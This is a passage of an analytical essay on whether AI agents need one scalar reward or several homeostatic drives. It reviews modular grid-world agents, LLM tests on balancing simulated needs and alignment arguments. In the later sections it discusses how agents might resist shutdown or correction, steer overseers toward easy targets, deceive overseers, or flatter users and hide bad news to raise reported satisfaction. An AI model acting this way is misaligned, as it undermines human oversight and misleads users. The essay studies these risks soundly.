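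Dulberg and colleagues suggest that a modular agent explores because its modules favor different actions, so when the agent acts on what one module has learned, the others learn about places their own estimates would not have led it to. Suppose the food module has learned which corner has food, but the water module has not learned which corner has water. While the agent is hungry, the food module's estimates dominate, and the water module learns about the places the agent visits. When the agent is full, the food module no longer steers it toward the food corner, and the other modules' preferences determine where it goes.

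This account is plausible, but the 2022 experiments do not rule out other explanations. Four networks that start from different random settings might explore more than a single network, even if all four had the same reward. The monolithic agent's reward also gave it less incentive to leave a corner where it had already eaten enough.

### Two agents with different goals

Both agents used the drive formula with n = 4 and m = 2. The monolithic agent's drive is the square root of the summed fourth powers of the four deviations. Each module has only one deviation, x, so its drive is √(x⁴) = x². The modules' rewards therefore add up to the reduction in the sum of squared deviations, which differs from the monolithic agent's reward whenever more than one level is off its setpoint. The score differs from both because it is a sum of plain deviations.

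The three can rank the same bodily states in three different orders. Lower is better in every column:

| State of the body | Monolithic agent's drive | Sum of the modules' drives | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level off by 3 | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| Two levels off by 2 | 5.7 | 8 | 4 |
| Three levels off by 2 | 6.9 | 12 | 6 |

The monolithic agent's objective favours three levels off by 2 over one level off by 3, while the modules' total and the score both favour the single deviation of 3. The monolithic objective uses fourth powers, which make the largest deviation dominate, whereas the score counts every unit of deviation equally. The modules use squares, which lie in between, so in this respect the score is closer to what the modular agent was trained to do. A monolithic agent that pursued its own goal perfectly could therefore still score worse than the modular agent.

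The formula may also explain why the monolithic agent overshot. Suppose an agent has filled its first level but the other three are still 4.5 units short, as at the start. Taking 2 units too many of the first resource gives the first module a penalty of 4, but it raises the monolithic agent's drive only from 35.07 to 35.30, a penalty of 0.23. Laurencon and colleagues had derived the general result that a large unmet need weakens the punishment for taking too much of another resource. An agent that is hardly punished for overeating has little reason to look for the other corners, so it may need more random actions to find them.

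The effect is far larger in the test where the researchers fixed one level at 20, which is 15 units above its setpoint. Suppose another level is 1 unit too low and the agent corrects it. Before the change, with the rest at their setpoints, both agents would get a reward of 1. Afterwards the responsible module still gets 1, but the monolithic agent gets

√(15⁴ + 1) − √(15⁴) ≈ 0.002

With one level fixed, the monolithic agent's reward for regulating the other three has shrunk by a factor of about 450. Dulberg and colleagues note that a fixed level brings no reward of its own, which is true for both agents. But under the monolithic agent's formula, the fixed level also reduces the reward from the other three. Regulating them is still the best policy, though the differences in reward that the agent would learn this from are now so small that ordinary errors in the network's estimates could hide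 them.

The reward may not explain the whole disturbance, because the monolithic network also received an unfamiliar input. All four modules received it too, but the modular agent coped. A module for water can learn to ignore the food level because that level never affects its reward. This is an advantage of separate rewards, but a monolithic agent with a different drive formula might share some of it. With n = 2 and m = 1, the drive is the sum of squares, so a fixed level doesn't affect the reward from the others. The monolithic agent would then have the same total reward as the modules combined.

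Dulberg and colleagues chose a discount factor of 0.5 because it worked best for the monolithic agent, then used it for the modular agent too. This may have held the modular agent back, but it also reduces the main weakness of adding up separate Q-learners, which is that each learns values as if it will choose every later action. At 0.5, a reward 10 steps away counts for less than a thousandth of an immediate one, so this mistake does little harm.

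### What later work adds

*Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), by the same four researchers, extended the comparison to more needs and a variety of environments, including ones that changed over time. The modular agents again explored without a separate exploration mechanism. They also adapted better to change than the single-reward agents and were better at keeping their levels stable as needs were added. Further analysis suggested that these advantages came from the exploration itself and from a more efficient representation of the task.

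These results make it less likely that the first experiment depended on one particular grid, but covering more environments does not remove the problem of unequal goals. The monolithic agents pursued "a single aggregate measure of success". If that measure weights the needs differently from the modules' total, the agents still differ in their goals as well as in how they learn. Unequal goals could even make the monolithic agent look worse as needs are added. With one level off by 3 and all the rest off by 2, the monolithic agent's reward for correcting one of the smaller deviations shrinks as the number of needs grows, while the module's reward for the same correction stays at 4.

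In *Composing the value signal for dopamine-mediated learning*, Mahajan and Seymour (2025) question the rule that multi-drive agents use to combine their modules. Separate Q-learners of the kind used by Dulberg and colleagues can make the mistake that sent the squirrel to the fork in the path. In an example with two juices that count equally, the best an agent can get is 3.5 on the left path and 4.5 on the right, but the learners' estimates combine to 5 for both paths, so the agent picks the worse path half the time.

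Their alternative, soft Q-learning, also rewards the agent for staying close to a default way of acting, such as choosing at random. Each learner's value estimates are then based on later choices being somewhat mixed instead of perfect for that learner. In a simulated building with four rooms and three possible goals, where the valuable goal changed every 1,000 episodes, this method collected more reward than three others, including ordinary Q-learning with separate values. All the methods Mahajan and Seymour compare can adapt their choices to a new priority, so the result shows that the learning rule matters even among agents that keep rewards apart. The comparison did not include a monolithic agent with several needs.

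Their proof that the separate values combine into the best policy also covers only a total reward that is a soft maximum of the separate rewards, which gives most weight to the largest. The modules in the grid world were meant to maximize the plain sum. They report that adding rewards also works better in their framework than with ordinary Q-learning.

The two groups also disagree about exploration. Mahajan and Seymour write that separate Q-learners need carefully reduced randomness to perform best, and cite work by Dulberg and colleagues in support. The 2022 grid-world experiment showed almost the opposite. This may be because needs that change as the agent eats push it from corner to corner, whereas a goal that stays valuable for 1,000 episodes does not.

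Dividing a network into modules can help even when an agent doesn't have several needs. *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation* compares modular and undivided networks on a task where they must weight observations against their own predictions. The undivided networks needed ten times as much training to learn this weighting, and still did worse in new conditions. Experiments on agents with several needs therefore have to separate the effect of having several networks from the effect of having several rewards.

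### A fair comparison

Five agents would be enough to distinguish these causes. All of them should receive the same inputs and have about the same number of parameters.

| Agent | Reward | What it would help to show |
|---|---|---|
| One network | Fall in the root of summed fourth powers | Reproduces the published monolithic agent |
| One network | Fall in the sum of squares | Whether the change of goal alone closes the gap |
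| One network that also predicts the reward from each need | Fall in the sum of squares | Whether information about each need is what helps |
| Four networks, all with the same reward | Fall in the sum of squares | Whether several networks explore better than one |
| Four networks, one need each | Fall in one squared deviation each | Reproduces the published modular agent |

The third agent matters most for the dispute over scalar reward. It learns from a separate reward for each need but chooses actions by a single total. If it did as well as the modular agent, the benefit of separate rewards would come from what the agent learns from them, and it would not need separate learners competing for control. That would support part of Vamplew and colleagues' argument that an agent learns more from a vector of rewards than from their sum. Defenders of scalar reward could also cite the result, since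 the agent would still be pursuing a single total.

Researchers should tune each agent separately, with the same number of trial runs for each, and report results over a range of discount factors. At higher discount factors, the modules' mistaken assumptions about the future should begin to reduce the modular agent's performance. Comparing it with a version that learns from the actions it actually takes, as Sarsa does, would show by how much.

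The score needs to be chosen as carefully as the reward. An experimenter could report each agent's performance on its own measure and the share of time that all the levels stay within a safe range. Neither agent was trained on the second measure, which is closer to what keeps an animal alive than any of the three sums.

Even if the modular agent clearly won such a test, the result would be about learning. The modules' rewards add up to one number, and the agent acts on the sum of their estimates, so the experiment compares two ways of pursuing a total. Hamidi and Deacon cite the two modular studies as evidence against the scalar assumption. The review by Yoshida and colleagues gives a narrower and better reading of the 2023 paper, as a sign that a modular design is more efficient in complex environments. To show that several needs cannot form one goal, an experiment would need a task that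 no single reward can express, such as keeping the average risk of death within a set limit.

### Single rewards that manage several needs

The monolithic agent in the grid world learned its task. In a preliminary test, Dulberg and colleagues trained ten agents at each of several setpoints, and the average level ended close to each setpoint, usually slightly below it. So a single reward was enough to regulate four needs, though learning took longer and required more random actions.

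*Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* sets a harder physical task. Its agent has a simulated four-legged body and controls the force at eight joints 20 times a second. It lives in a walled area with ten red and ten blue food balls, each colour supplying one nutrient. Eating a ball adds 0.1 to its nutrient, and both nutrients run down continuously. The agent dies if either nutrient falls to −1 or rises to +1. If it starts at its setpoint and eats nothing, it dies after about five and a half minutes of simulated time. To survive a full 50-minute episode, it has to eat about 90 balls of each colour, and it has to learn to walk before it can reach any.

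The agent learns all this from one reward, which is 100 times the fall in its drive, minus small penalties for tilting its body and for effort. The drive is the sum of the two squared deviations. The modules in the grid world had the same total, but here a single learner receives it, and it works for a task with much more complicated movements. The study includes no modular agent for comparison, so it cannot show which design would have learned faster.

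The nutrition model's main purpose was to compare the agent's diet with that of real animals. It reproduces the rules of compromise of both migratory and desert locusts, using the same reward but a different metabolism for each. Desert locusts eat until their surplus of one nutrient equals their shortage of the other. To reproduce this rule, the simulated body converts the surplus nutrient to cover the shortage. An animal with 3.3 units too much protein and 3.3 units too little carbohydrate is therefore at its setpoint and stops eating.

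Without nutrient conversion, the drive formula reaches that point only with a very large exponent. Desert locusts are therefore weaker evidence about the exponent than they seem, because an ordinary squared drive would give the same result in an animal that converts nutrients. The pattern follows largely from the modellers' assumption that the animal does so. A physiologist could test this by measuring how much surplus protein a locust turns into energy. The modellers also changed the agent's long-term diet by weighting one nutrient more heavily than the other, so engineers could adjust such an agent without changing its body.

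The continuous-time agent in *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* also has one learner and two resources. It explores an unknown environment, learns where the resources are, and keeps its internal levels in balance. The paper contrasts this design with the modular one and justifies the single learner on biological grounds, as a way to imitate one autonomous animal. This justification is weak because an animal can act as one body even if its brain has several learners.

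These agents regulate two to four needs with one reward. Their results don't show whether one reward would also work for ten or twenty needs, and Laurencon and colleagues expect a single learner to struggle with that many.

### Language models with two needs

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, learn mainly by predicting text. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether two of them, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, could regulate simulated needs described to them in words. Each model did every task 10 times, with 100 steps per run.

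In the simplest homeostatic task, a model read its current internal level and replied with the number of potatoes to eat. Random changes also moved the level up or down. If the level was too high, the model just had to eat nothing and wait. Both models mostly managed this.

The models did much worse with two levels, although the two were independent and resources were unlimited. A model would often regulate both for a while, then keep consuming for one that was already too high. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both levels near their target of 100 for about 40 steps, then let the second climb until it was 227 units too high. In another, its consumption for the second level rose from 15 to 325 in steps of 5, with a few interruptions. That level ended 10,978 units above its target, while the first stayed close to its own.

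Pihlakas and Kuriakose give no failure rates because they wanted to illustrate kinds of failure, not rank models. They published the full records, so others could count the failures. Their earlier post with Gupta, *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, reports that some runs went well to the end, but that once a model started to fail, it usually did not recover.

Another task let the models harvest up to 10 units per step, divided between two goals. Each additional unit of the same kind was worth less, so splitting the harvest was best. Claude 3.5 Haiku began close to an even split, but in one run it gave everything to the first goal from step 11 onward and finished with 1,076 units of one and 154 of the other. A hint that balance was better improved the results but did not prevent all such failures.

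Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare this behaviour to a runaway optimizer, a system that pursues one quantity without limit. The comparison fits the outcome better than the process. With unlimited resources, a model maximizing that quantity could have requested a million units at once, whereas adding 5 each time looks more like continuing a number pattern. So does a run of the harvesting task in which GPT-4o mini split its 10 units 5–5, then 4–6, 3–7, 2–8, 1–9 and 0–10, and stayed at 0–10 until the end.

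*BioBlue* lists copying of recent actions as one possible cause of the runaway behaviour, and another version of its abstract gives this as the main hypothesis. That version adds that nobody knows why the behaviour appears only with several objectives. Another proposed cause is training language models on weighted sums of goals such as helpfulness and harmlessness, which can favour extremes. The experiments do not test this because they do not vary how the models were trained. The rewards in the homeostatic tasks also included a bonus for consuming, which may have encouraged excess, although the models coped with such a reward when they had only one level to regulate.

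The models received a separate reward for each objective, which is the most relevant detail for the dispute over scalar reward. They received these rewards as text and were not trained on them, so their failures provide little evidence about what an agent could learn from a single reward. The failures do show that an agent can neglect an objective even when each one is reported separately.

Both models date from 2024, and far more capable ones have since replaced them. The nearest evidence on newer models comes from a different task. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) put models in charge of simulated stock trading and measured how far they strayed from their assigned goal. Recent models generally resisted drift better than older ones under the original conditions. Many were still susceptible when they first read a record of earlier steps that pulled them away from the goal. Even then, GPT models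 and the Gemini 2.5 Flash family switched at once when the assigned goal changed from profit to an environmental one. A more explicit initial instruction also helped some models.

That susceptibility to earlier steps is consistent with the idea that models fail with two needs because they copy their past answers. An experimenter could test this by running the homeostatic task on current models with and without the record of those answers. Models do not need the record to choose well, because each message states the current levels. If copying is the cause, models without the record should keep both levels near the target for all 100 steps.

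## How to apply the evidence to the design of artificial agents

Engineers have good reason to study animals, which can look after themselves for years in places that nobody prepared for them. But the argument that machines should have several drives because animals do needs at least three more premises:

- Evolution favoured several drives because they work better than one.
- The conditions that made them work better also hold for machines.
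- Designers want from a machine what natural selection favours in an animal.

Animal motivation may not be a good model for artificial agents. Evolution modifies existing animals, so a new need could come with its own sensor and circuit even if a combined signal would have worked better. Hamidi and Deacon quote Herbert Simon's view that organisms adapt well enough to "satisfice" and do not generally optimize. Designers also want different traits from those that natural selection favours. Selection can favour a squirrel that thrives at its neighbours' expense, but the buyer of a kitchen robot wants one that people can safely switch off.

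The argument that a single scalar reward is enough to produce intelligence also has gaps. Natural selection produced intelligence while favouring a single quantity, fitness, but it took hundreds of millions of years, and no animal ever received fitness as a reward.

### Why a limited agent may need a different reward

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, treat evolution as a search for good reward functions. If F(h) is an agent's fitness over its whole life h, the best reward function is the one that maximizes the expected value of F(h) when the agent learns from it. The expectation covers all the environments the agent might face.

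They tested this idea in a simulated world with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness counted only the steps on which the agent was fed, so drinking did not raise it directly. But a thirsty agent could not eat, and after a drink it had a 10% chance at each step of becoming thirsty again. They tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a number to every combination of hunger and thirst, and let agents learn for 75,000 steps.

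The reward functions that beat the best food-only one all penalized thirst. The best gave a hungry agent −0.05 per step if it was also thirsty and −0.01 if it was not. Some others kept the agent free of thirst far more of the time, but it then ate too rarely.

A designer who only wants an agent to get food may therefore do best with a reward that also penalizes thirst. This helps to explain why animals want things other than offspring. But the best reward in the experiment was still a single number, so the experiment doesn't explain why a brain would keep its signals for food and water separate.

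The same method can produce something like play. In another experiment, the agent had to open boxes to get food, but every box was empty for the first 10,000 steps. The best reward function penalised a hungry agent slightly less for a half-open box than for most other situations, so the agent practised opening boxes and could eat as soon as food appeared.

*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, describes a more extreme case. A simulated bird looked for worms at the ends of three corridors and could not see a worm until it reached it. The bird also had no memory of where it had just looked, so it kept expecting food where it had already found some. With a reward only for eating, it ate about 1 worm in 10,000 steps, compared with 61 when it moved at random. With the best reward function, which put most of its weight on actions the bird had not tried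 recently, it ate 409.

Improving the bird's memory helped more than improving its reward. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010), an agent that could keep track of which corridors it had checked ate about 115 worms per 1,000 steps, compared with 75 for the forgetful bird with the best reward.

In a version where the agent could see the worm, which was up to eight steps away, they also varied how many steps ahead the agent could plan. An agent that could plan eight steps ahead did as well as possible when rewarded only for eating. An agent that did not plan at all acted randomly whatever its reward. For agents that planned between one and seven steps ahead, a different reward helped, sometimes as much as planning two more steps ahead would have.

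The economists Samuelson and Swinkels reached a similar conclusion about evolution. An animal would leave the most descendants by wanting only descendants if it fully understood the world, but without that understanding it does better if it also values eating and sex.

### Which of these reasons apply to machines

Animals get little feedback on their fitness. A squirrel breeds only once or twice a year and can't learn from its own death, so hunger and pain have to guide it in the meantime. An artificial agent has the same problem if it takes months to find out whether it has succeeded. Vamplew and colleagues cite work in which splitting one reward into several related ones helped artificial agents learn. But many tasks give quick feedback, and a designer can often add more.

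Slow learning limits software less than it limits animals. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) describes AlphaProof, an AI system that started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs and generated a hundred million more with a program that checks proofs, which is far more practice than an animal gets. A robot that learns in the physical world is closer to an animal's situation, because it cannot speed up time and a bad fall may break it.

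Every artificial agent has limited memory and foresight, so this reason still applies. It should eventually matter less as agents improve, though the planning experiment suggests that the decline need not be steady. An agent that is too weak to use a helpful reward may start to benefit from it after improving.

The designer of an artificial agent also has to write down a reward, and can get it wrong. Evolution does not have this problem because selection acts on results, so a squirrel whose drives lead it astray leaves fewer young. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) contrasts the problem of a misspecified reward with the one studied by Singh and his co-authors, in which the agent is limited but the designer's objective is correct. It proposes that an agent treat its reward as evidence of what the designer wants. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) likewise models an agent that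 optimizes a proxy for its designer's preferences because the preferences are too complex to specify exactly.

Having several drives might make such mistakes less harmful, since one objective could restrain another. Animals provide little evidence on this point because their drives, unlike a designer's list of objectives, went through many generations of selection.

### Three design choices

People who recommend copying animals often combine three choices:

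- The agent can receive one reward or several.
- Its objectives can be targets that it can reach or quantities to maximize.
- It can have one learner or several.

The choices are independent. The table shows rewards for a robot that collects pebbles and, in the second row, shells as well.

| | Target to reach | Quantity to maximize |
|---|---|---|
| **One reward** | Fall in the squared gap between its pebbles and 100 | 1 per pebble |
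| **Two rewards** | The same for pebbles and, separately, for shells | 1 per pebble and, separately, 1 per shell |

A single reward can produce satiation if it includes a target. If the robot gets 1 for its hundredth pebble and −1 for the next, it stops at 100. Separate rewards for pebbles and shells, without targets, do not produce satiation. With any positive weights, another pebble or shell raises the robot's score, and even if the score is the lower of the two totals, the robot can always raise it by collecting one of each. An argument for satiation is therefore not an argument for vector rewards. Homeostatic reinforcement learning, as Yoshida and colleagues describe it, already combines a single reward with a target.

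Each of the four designs could have one learner or several. Even the robot with one reward could have several networks that all learn from that reward, which might help the robot explore.

A limit on the total reward does not guarantee that the agent will stop, either. Suppose a robot with n pebbles scores 1 − ½ⁿ. Its score can never reach 1, but each new pebble still raises it. The robot will stop only if collecting also carries a penalty that eventually exceeds the gain.

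### The case for keeping rewards separate

"Reward Is Enough", by Silver and colleagues, suggests that an agent rewarded for each round pebble it collects might learn to understand tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help, and build a corporation. Vamplew and colleagues compare this pebble collector to the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine uses up all available resources to make paperclips. They recommend giving such an agent further objectives, such as safety and obedience to the law.

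The danger comes from pursuing one thing without limit and ignoring the rest. A single reward can also account for safety if, for example, the designer subtracts 1,000 from it for each person the agent injures. An agent with separate rewards for pebbles and safety would still ignore anything the designer left out, such as damage to the beach.

Vamplew and colleagues' technical argument concerns thresholds. Suppose a robot should collect as many pebbles as it can, provided that it has done no more than 3 units of damage by the end of the day. Because the robot might repair some damage later, they argue that a scalar reward can't be given until the end of the day, which makes learning slow. But a designer can score the robot as if the day ended now and reward each change in the score. If the robot has 20 pebbles, a fourth unit of damage brings an immediate reward of −20, and repairing it brings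 +20. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the final score. The robot needs to know its running totals of pebbles and damage, though, and they reasonably ask why it shouldn't learn from those totals directly.

The best arguments for predicting each kind of reward separately concern what people can do with an agent after it has learned. If a driving agent predicts delays and collisions separately, people can use its predictions to see that turning left takes a few seconds longer but halves the chance of hitting someone. If it has learned only totals, they can see only that turning left had the higher total.

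Separate predictions also make the agent easier to correct. Vamplew and colleagues propose a cycle in which the agent learns good policies for many possible weightings, someone selects a policy, and an overseer reviews the results. If the balance was wrong, the overseer can choose another policy without retraining, but adding a new objective requires changing the system itself.

In one example from the literature, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory. The factory's AI system recognizes an animal but has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. With separate estimates, it can detect its uncertainty about which trade-off people want, and then call someone or shut down safely. If the parrot is about to fly into the machinery, the system has to act immediately and report its decision for review.

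These are good reasons to record and predict each reward separately, but they don't justify having competing learners, because a single learner could make the separate predictions and act on their total.

Keeping rewards separate takes more computing, especially with many objectives. If a designer considers weights that sum to one, in steps of a tenth, two objectives allow 11 weightings and six allow 3,003. Many of these will lead to the same policy, but the agent still has more to learn. The methods are also less mature. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley estimated in early 2022 that work on such methods made up less than 1% of reinforcement learning research.

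Someone must still choose the weights. A self-driving car has to balance travel time, energy use and the risk of harm, and its engineers may be the wrong people to decide how. With separate rewards, others can choose after they have seen the options. This is an improvement, but people who disagree about the risk will still disagree about how the car should behave. Vamplew and colleagues also accept that a superintelligent system might deceive its overseers, or reason in ways too complex for them to follow.

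### The case for targets that an agent can reach

Pihlakas (2025), in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, argues that machines should have objectives like the body's, where too much is as harmful as too little. An agent with a target of 100 paperclips would make them and then stop. Pihlakas suggests a penalty that is a weighted sum of squared gaps, like the drive formula with n = 2 and m = 1, which gives the agent a reason to keep its objectives in balance.

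This formula produces one number, so it supports bounded objectives more than it supports separate rewards. It also differs from a simple limit on effort, because the agent actively avoids excess. The earlier paper *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) introduced simulated environments for testing whether agents handle bounded objectives of this kind.

An agent with a target can still work without limit if it has to be certain of reaching the target. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that it has miscounted its paperclips, a wrong count reduces its reward by 1, and each recount cuts the chance of error by a factor of ten. The first recount raises expected reward by 0.009 and the second by 0.0009. Every recount adds some expected reward, so an agent with nothing else to do will keep counting. If each recount also reduces reward by 0.005, the agent stops after one.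 Pihlakas makes the same point about safety checks, which could take up all of an agent's resources unless they too have diminishing returns.

Targets that are nearly out of reach cause a different problem. If one objective is 10 units from its target, moving it 0.1 units closer reduces the squared penalty by about 2. Fully meeting another objective that is 1 unit from its target reduces the penalty by only 1. The agent may therefore neglect needs it could easily meet in order to make slight progress on one that is nearly out of reach. Pihlakas concludes that the agent must sometimes abandon an objective, but the formula does not determine when.

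Pihlakas also expects homeostatic agents to accept correction more readily, because they assume that their targets may change. Whether they do depends on how they evaluate a change. Suppose an agent's target for a room is 20°C and people want to raise it to 25°C. If the agent judges the future by its present target, it has a reason to prevent the change. If it judges the future by whatever target it will have then, it has a reason to steer people toward targets that are easy to meet. Pihlakas wants an agent that neither resists changes to its targets nor tries to influence them, and acknowledges that the details still need work.

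### Agents that have to keep themselves alive

In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) argue for artificial agents that can be damaged and die. Such an agent would have to maintain itself, which would give it a reason to understand the world and preserve its influence over future states, which they call empowerment. They argue that it may come to protect other agents too, since those agents can increase or reduce this influence.

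A mortal agent would probably be cautious about actions it cannot undo, which would be useful in a powerful machine. But shared vulnerability does not reliably lead to care. Hawks eat squirrels even though both are mortal. A machine that protects people because they expand its options has less reason to do so once it can manage without them.

An experiment with two simulated agents counts against the idea that vulnerability alone leads to care. Each agent had to maintain homeostasis to survive, but an agent that could only observe its partner's state did not help it. Agents helped only when the researchers included the partner's deviation from its setpoint in the agent's own drive. The helping therefore came from the researchers' choice of reward, and a scalar reward was enough to produce it.

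Empowerment is also a quantity to maximize, so adding it to a homeostatic agent gives up some of the safety that Pihlakas hopes to gain from bounded targets. Hamidi and Deacon add that building in a drive for empowerment replaces one human-designed objective with another.

Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that an agent motivated to persist might resist being shut down, but they reply that a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be more dangerous. That comparison would need evidence, and designers have a third option, building agents with no drive to preserve themselves.

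How strongly a homeostatic agent resists shutdown depends on how the designer scores shutdown. Suppose the reward is the fall in drive and rewards end when the agent is switched off. A robot with a low battery then has a reason to stay on, because it would lose the reward for recharging. Once fully charged, it loses nothing by being switched off and avoids the small penalties for running down its battery again. But if the designer counts the battery's decline after shutdown, the robot is penalized for being switched off and has a reason to resist at any charge level.

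An agent that regulates something outside its body can also have a reason to protect itself. For example, a machine that has to keep a room at 20°C has a reason to stay on if the room will get cold without it. An agent that has to finish a single task, such as making 100 paperclips, has less reason to protect itself than one that has to maintain something forever.

### Rewards that users can adjust

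In their 2025 essay, Silver and Sutton want agents to learn from grounded rewards, meaning measured effects of their actions, such as exam results or heart rate. They accept that people would not seem able to steer an AI system toward whatever goal they choose if it pursued only one such signal.

They propose a neural network that takes information from the user and the environment and outputs a scalar reward. If a user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken, and the user's feedback then adjusts the combination. User satisfaction is the higher-level goal, and the measured signals guide the agent from moment to moment, much as thirst guided the agents whose fitness depended only on food.

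This design is closer to a multi-objective one than the 2021 paper's, because it keeps several signals separate until the network combines them. The agent still learns from the combined number, so it would need new experience if the user started to care more about sleep. Silver and Sutton could avoid this by adding separate predictions for each signal while keeping the scalar reward.

User feedback alone does not make the reward safe. An agent that maximizes reported satisfaction can increase its reward by flattering the user or hiding bad news. The essay *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* agrees with Silver and Sutton that agents will acquire superhuman abilities mainly through experience, but argues that the two have not shown how to control such agents' goals.

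Defenders of scalar reward can point to working systems that show one reward can produce great skill. AlphaProof was the first program to achieve medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Silver and Sutton also list reinforcement learning systems that matched or beat people at Go, chess, poker and several video games. But these systems had a clear objective from the start, since a game has a winner and a proof is either valid or not. They provide less evidence about how to balance aims that conflict.

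### What language models add

The leading language models of late 2026 learn in stages. A model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing, and acquires much of its knowledge and skill with language from this. Later, in reinforcement learning, it receives some rewards from a second model trained to imitate human judgments of answers, and others from automatic checks, such as whether a computer program passes its tests. Developers usually combine these scores into one number.

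Combining scores raises the same problems as combining bodily needs. A high score for helpfulness can hide a low one for safety, and whichever score varies more will dominate the sum. Developers can rescale the scores to vary equally, but that is also a choice about how much each score matters.

Designers could instead treat safety as a separate constraint, making the model as helpful as possible while keeping its average rate of harmful answers below a limit. One way is to raise the penalty for harm when the rate is above the limit and lower it when the rate is below. At any moment the model learns from a single number, but the rule for calculating that number changes. For the squirrel with a 5% cap on its risk of death, the penalty would settle near 100 units of food, the level at which its two trips are equally good.

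Language models are weaker evidence for the reward-is-enough hypothesis than their abilities suggest, because they learn so much before they receive any reward. Training to predict text does minimize a single number, the prediction error, but the model is not acting in an environment to earn reward. The later stages of training, which use reward, are better evidence that a combined reward can improve a system that serves many purposes.

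Working systems are now much better evidence than analogies with animals about whether a scalar reward can train a highly capable machine. These systems are less informative about whether separate rewards would make the same machine safer or easier to correct. The tests in which language models neglected one of two simulated needs do not settle that question either, because nobody had trained the models on those needs.

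In a direct test, researchers would train two copies of the same language model and score both copies' answers in the same way for helpfulness, accuracy and safety. One copy would learn only from the weighted total of the scores. The other would also learn to predict each score, but would still choose its answers by the weighted total. The researchers would then change the weights and measure how much retraining each copy needed and how often it neglected the objective with the lowest weight.

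A robot that has to manage its battery, temperature and wear over years of continuous learning is more like an animal than a language model. Even for such a robot, engineers can build both designs and compare them.
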